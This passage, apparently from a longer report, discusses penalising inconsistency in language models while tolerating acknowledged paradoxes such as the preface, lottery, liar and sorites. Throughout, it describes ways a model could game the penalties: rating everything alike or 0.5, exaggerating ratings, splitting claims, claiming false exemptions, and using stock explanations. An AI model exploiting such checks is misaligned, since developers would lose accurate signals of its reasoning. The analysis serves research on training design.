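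*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that stated confidence may be learned rhetoric and calibration may carry over poorly to specialised subjects. People who write about insect consciousness usually sound unsure, so a model could report 0.6 confidence that insects are conscious just by imitating them. Its record on questions with known answers would not show whether it had weighed the arguments or copied the tone.

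## Penalties that leave room for acknowledged inconsistency

Developers can penalise some inconsistencies without penalising all of them. Almost everyone agrees that a model should not deny that whales have hair because it overlooked that they are mammals, or change its view of free will to suit the user. There are at least five ways to discourage such faults without forcing a model to resolve a paradox.

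### Penalising only changes under rewording or pressure

The most cautious penalty applies only when a model's answer to a question changes with the wording, or after a user says which answer they prefer. A model can keep every claim in the preface, lottery, liar and sorites paradoxes without being penalised, as long as it keeps them in every wording. For the same reason, the penalty doesn't train a model to notice when two different claims conflict.

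A penalty that leaves room for acknowledged inconsistency would still correct a real fault. A researcher commenting on Oesterheld's post reports that models were surprisingly inconsistent on pairs of questions such as "Which of A or B is more Y?" and "Which of A or B is less Y?"

Inconsistency under pressure from a user is harder to test than inconsistency across different wordings, because the user may also have a good argument, and a model should be free to change its mind after hearing one. Developers could penalise a change of view only when the user gives an opinion without a reason. They could also present the same argument twice, once from a user who likes its conclusion and once from a user who dislikes it, and penalise any difference in the model's response.

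A model could exploit a rewording penalty by rating everything alike. Oesterheld's remedy is to divide by the variance of the ratings, but this can reward exaggeration. Suppose a model's ratings of two wordings typically differ by 0.1, and its ratings of different arguments have a standard deviation of 0.2. Its inconsistency is 0.1²/0.2² = 0.25. If it instead rates half the arguments 0 and half 1, the standard deviation rises to 0.5. Even if rewording then flips one rating in 25, its inconsistency falls to 0.04/0.25 = 0.16. Exaggerating in the same way would turn a confidence of 0.85 in each of the three heap claims into certainty about all of them.

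Researchers have already trained models to answer reworded questions consistently, but not questions about philosophy. Oesterheld has reworded philosophical questions only to evaluate models.

### Penalising incoherent probabilities

A developer who wants a model to detect conflicts between claims can ask it for probabilities and penalise the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting at those odds. The model can then still give a high probability to every claim in the preface, the lottery and the long sorites. In the liar and the short sorites, it has to lower its probabilities overall, but it does not have to reject any particular claim.

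The liar paradox also needs an exemption. To avoid penalising models that accept Kripke's account of it, developers would have to drop any check that assumes a disputed rule of logic. Caie's argument suggests another exemption, for claims whose truth depends on how confident the model is in them.

Dragonevskiy has trained small models with a penalty of this kind, and some of them exploited it by answering 0.5 to everything.

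Training will rarely make a model fully coherent, so it matters whether becoming *less* incoherent is an improvement. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel proved in 2017 that it can be. Moving a person's incoherent credences any part of the way in a straight line towards the nearest coherent ones makes them more accurate, whatever the truth turns out to be. This holds if we measure inaccuracy by squared error or in any of several similar ways.

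In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek discusses an example that shows the strength and limits of this result. Joshua has a credence of 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails. A bettor can buy two tickets from him for 20 cents each, one that pays $1 on heads and one that pays $1 on tails, and is sure to collect $1.

| Credence in heads | Credence in tails | Guaranteed profit from $1 tickets | Squared error if heads | Squared error if tails |
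|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | $0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | $0.30 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | $0 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Moving halfway towards them lowers both Joshua's error and the bettor's profit, however the coin lands.

But suppose Joshua knows that the coin has only a 0.2 chance of landing heads. He should keep his credence in heads and raise his credence in tails to 0.8. His error will be 1.28 if the coin lands heads, but his expected error is only 0.32, compared with 0.5 for the nearest coherent credences.

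Moving to 0.5 and 0.5 could also lead Joshua to choose worse bets. Suppose he can choose between a safe bet, which pays $3 for heads and $4 for tails, and a risky one, which loses $1 for heads and pays $6 for tails. Given the coin's bias, the risky bet is worth $4.60 on average and the safe one $3.80. If Joshua decides by his credence in heads, he now chooses the risky bet, but he would switch to the safe one if that credence rose above 1/3, as it would if he moved to 0.5. Konek concludes that the size of a guaranteed loss is a poor measure of how well someone's credences guide their actions. A conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster may both be perfectly coherent, in which case neither faces a guaranteed loss.

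A penalty on incoherence alone would therefore reward 0.5 and 0.5 as much as 0.2 and 0.8, even if the model knew about the bias. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that other ways of becoming coherent will reduce error. If a model goes from 0.85 for each heap claim to 1, 1 and 0, it becomes coherent. But if the only false claim is one it is now certain of, its squared error rises from 0.77 to 2.

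There may also be a limit to how much coherence developers should want. *Accuracy and Coherence*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes a trade-off in which, past a certain point, changes that make reasoning more accurate often make it less coherent. If models face the same trade-off, a strong penalty could discourage useful ways of thinking.

### Scaling the penalty by how concentrated the conflict is

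If developers want yes-or-no answers, they could penalise a conflict lightly when it is spread over many claims and heavily when it involves only a few. This requires a measure of inconsistency. The computer scientists Hunter and Konieczny, in *Approaches to Measuring Inconsistent Information*, describe one by K. M. Knight, who asks how probable we can make every claim in a set at the same time. If the claims are consistent, they can all have a probability of 1. If they form a minimally inconsistent set of $n$ claims, the best we can do is to give each a probability of $(n-1)/n$, which is the limit we found for the threshold for belief. The shortfall from 1 is

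$$1 - \frac{n-1}{n} = \frac{1}{n}.$$

| Inconsistent set | Number of claims | Penalty of $1/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | 2 | 0.50 |
| The liar, or the short sorites | 3 | 0.33 |
| A book of 100 claims and its preface | 101 | 0.01 |
| A lottery with 100 tickets and one winner | 101 | 0.01 |
| The long sorites | 1,002 | 0.001 |

This scale fits the argument from accuracy well, because it barely penalises the preface, the lottery and the long sorites but substantially penalises the liar and the short sorites. But it reflects only one of Makinson's two criteria for keeping an inconsistent set of beliefs, since it ignores how much would be lost by removing the inconsistency.

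Hunter and Konieczny (2008), in *Measuring Inconsistency through Minimal Inconsistent Sets*, arrive at the same number by measuring how much each claim contributes to a conflict. A claim gets a share of $1/n$ for every minimally inconsistent set of $n$ claims it belongs to. They prove that these shares match the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing what a group achieves among its members.

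However, the shares within each such set add up to 1, whatever its size. If developers set a model's penalty by adding up these shares, an author with 101 conflicting beliefs would get the same penalty as someone who believed the three liar claims. To penalise the author less, developers would have to apply a single penalty of $1/n$ to the whole set.

The shares are also a poor guide to which claim to give up. Suppose someone believes that a shop is open, that it is closed, and that it is closed for a holiday. The first claim conflicts with both of the others, so its share is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and each of theirs is 1/2. Dropping the first claim would remove both conflicts, even though it may well be true.

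A model could lower its penalty on this scale by splitting its claims. The penalty is 0.5 for claiming both that a bridge is safe and that it is not. It falls to 0.01 for claiming separately that each of the bridge's 99 parts is safe, and then that at least one part is not. Hunter and Konieczny think that a measure may reasonably depend on how people divide up their claims. A customer who lists "A and B" as one requirement for a computer system may mean that neither is any use without the other. But that reason doesn't apply when a model gets reward by dividing its claims more finely, so developers would have to fix the list of claims themselves.

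A large set can also be unreasonable in a way that its size does not reveal. If Anita were still 0.999 confident of each of her 100 quiz answers after hearing that exactly one was wrong, her doubts would add up to 0.1 when they should add up to 1, but the penalty would still be just 0.01. By contrast, a follower of Priest who says that the liar sentence is both true and not true would face the maximum penalty of 1, because the whole contradiction is in one claim.

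Other measures would rank the paradoxes differently. Counting minimally inconsistent sets, for example, gives both the preface and the liar a score of 1. In *On the Expressivity of Inconsistency Measures*, Thimm compares 15 measures and notes that researchers disagree about which requirements a good one should meet. Even the crudest measure, which gives 1 to every inconsistent set and 0 to every consistent one, meets many of these requirements.

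Computer scientists developed these measures for uses such as databases and software specifications, and programs can compute them for claims written in logical notation. Scaling by concentration is still only a proposal for training language models.

### Waiving the penalty for an explained inconsistency

Developers could instead exempt a model from the penalty if it acknowledges the inconsistency, naming the claims that cannot all be true and explaining why it is keeping them. They could check that the claims conflict and that removing any one of them would end the conflict.

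Hunter and Konieczny give good reasons for wanting such reports. If a taxpayer claims six children on one form and none on another, the tax office should keep both records, because the conflict may be evidence of fraud. They think an answer of the form "A seems to be true, but there is a conflict about it" can be more useful than no answer. They also warn that resolving conflicts too early when planning software can force an arbitrary choice.

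An exemption could cover all four paradoxes, but the acceptable reasons would differ. In the preface case, the model could say that each claim is well supported and that it expects a few errors. That reason would not be enough for the liar paradox, which arises from only three claims. There the model might say that it is using the claims as working assumptions while it looks for the mistake, or that it rejects explosion.

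A model could exploit an exemption for acknowledged inconsistencies by calling every mistake a paradox, so developers would have to attach a small penalty to each exemption. Suppose a model loses 1 point for an unexplained inconsistency and 0.1 for an exemption. If it can find its mistake about whales with extra thinking that deducts only 0.02, it scores better by finding the mistake than by claiming an exemption. But it may lose nothing for dropping a claim about free will, because there is no answer key. It could then avoid the 0.1 penalty by settling that paradox without an argument, so penalising exemptions would bring back premature resolution.

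Developers could prevent this by applying the same 0.1 penalty when the model drops a claim without giving a good argument against it. Settling the paradox without such an argument would then score no better than leaving it open.

A model would still ask for an exemption when finding an ordinary mistake took effort worth more than 0.1 points. Developers could plant contradictions whose solutions they know and penalise the model for calling them paradoxes. If one exemption in twenty concerned a planted contradiction and the penalty were 5 points, a model that could not tell which ones were planted would expect to lose 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 points for each exemption. It would then look for any mistake that took effort worth less than 0.35 points to find. However, a model might learn to recognise planted contradictions by their subject and keep asking for exemptions whenever the question was philosophical.

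The model might also learn a stock explanation. Developers could test for this. If the model says it keeps a claim because the evidence is strong, they can ask again with much weaker evidence and see whether it gives the same reason.

This design, too, is only a proposal. It depends more than the others on someone judging reasons well, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' experiment is a reason not to leave that judgement to the model itself.

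### Using consistency to find questions

Developers could also run all these checks without using the results in training. When a model's answers conflict, developers would pass the conflict to a person, or to a model with more time to think, much as the quizmaster's announcement might prompt Anita to check an encyclopedia. The model would not be penalised for keeping the claims in any of the four paradoxes.

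Measures of inconsistency are more useful for deciding where to start resolving conflicts than for setting penalties. Hunter and Konieczny describe a score that counts how many minimally inconsistent sets would disappear if we removed a given claim. In the shop example, the claim that it is open scores 2 and the others score 1, so it makes sense to check first whether the shop is open. Conflicts also differ in importance. Two reports that disagree about who won a World Cup match conflict more seriously than two that disagree about who refereed it. Similarly, a conflict about moral responsibility could affect much more of a model's advice than one about the liar sentence.

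People have to do more of the work this way, and ordinary contradictions remain until someone deals with them. But the effort can be worthwhile, since Liao and colleagues resolved about a fifth of their judge's inconsistencies just by rewriting the rules it applied.

Researchers have used consistency to evaluate models on philosophical material in Oesterheld's experiment and in the Conceptual Reasoning Index. A model has little opportunity to exploit a score that never affects its training, but developers who use the score to choose between models or prompts may select ones that exploit it. Oesterheld noticed this risk when some of his randomly generated prompts contained only examples of arguments with very low ratings, which could lead a model to rate everything low and so appear consistent. His correction for overall variation is meant to prevent this, but any score that developers select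 for can have a similar weakness. Developers could guard against it by keeping some checks out of the selection process and testing whether the models they choose do equally well on those.
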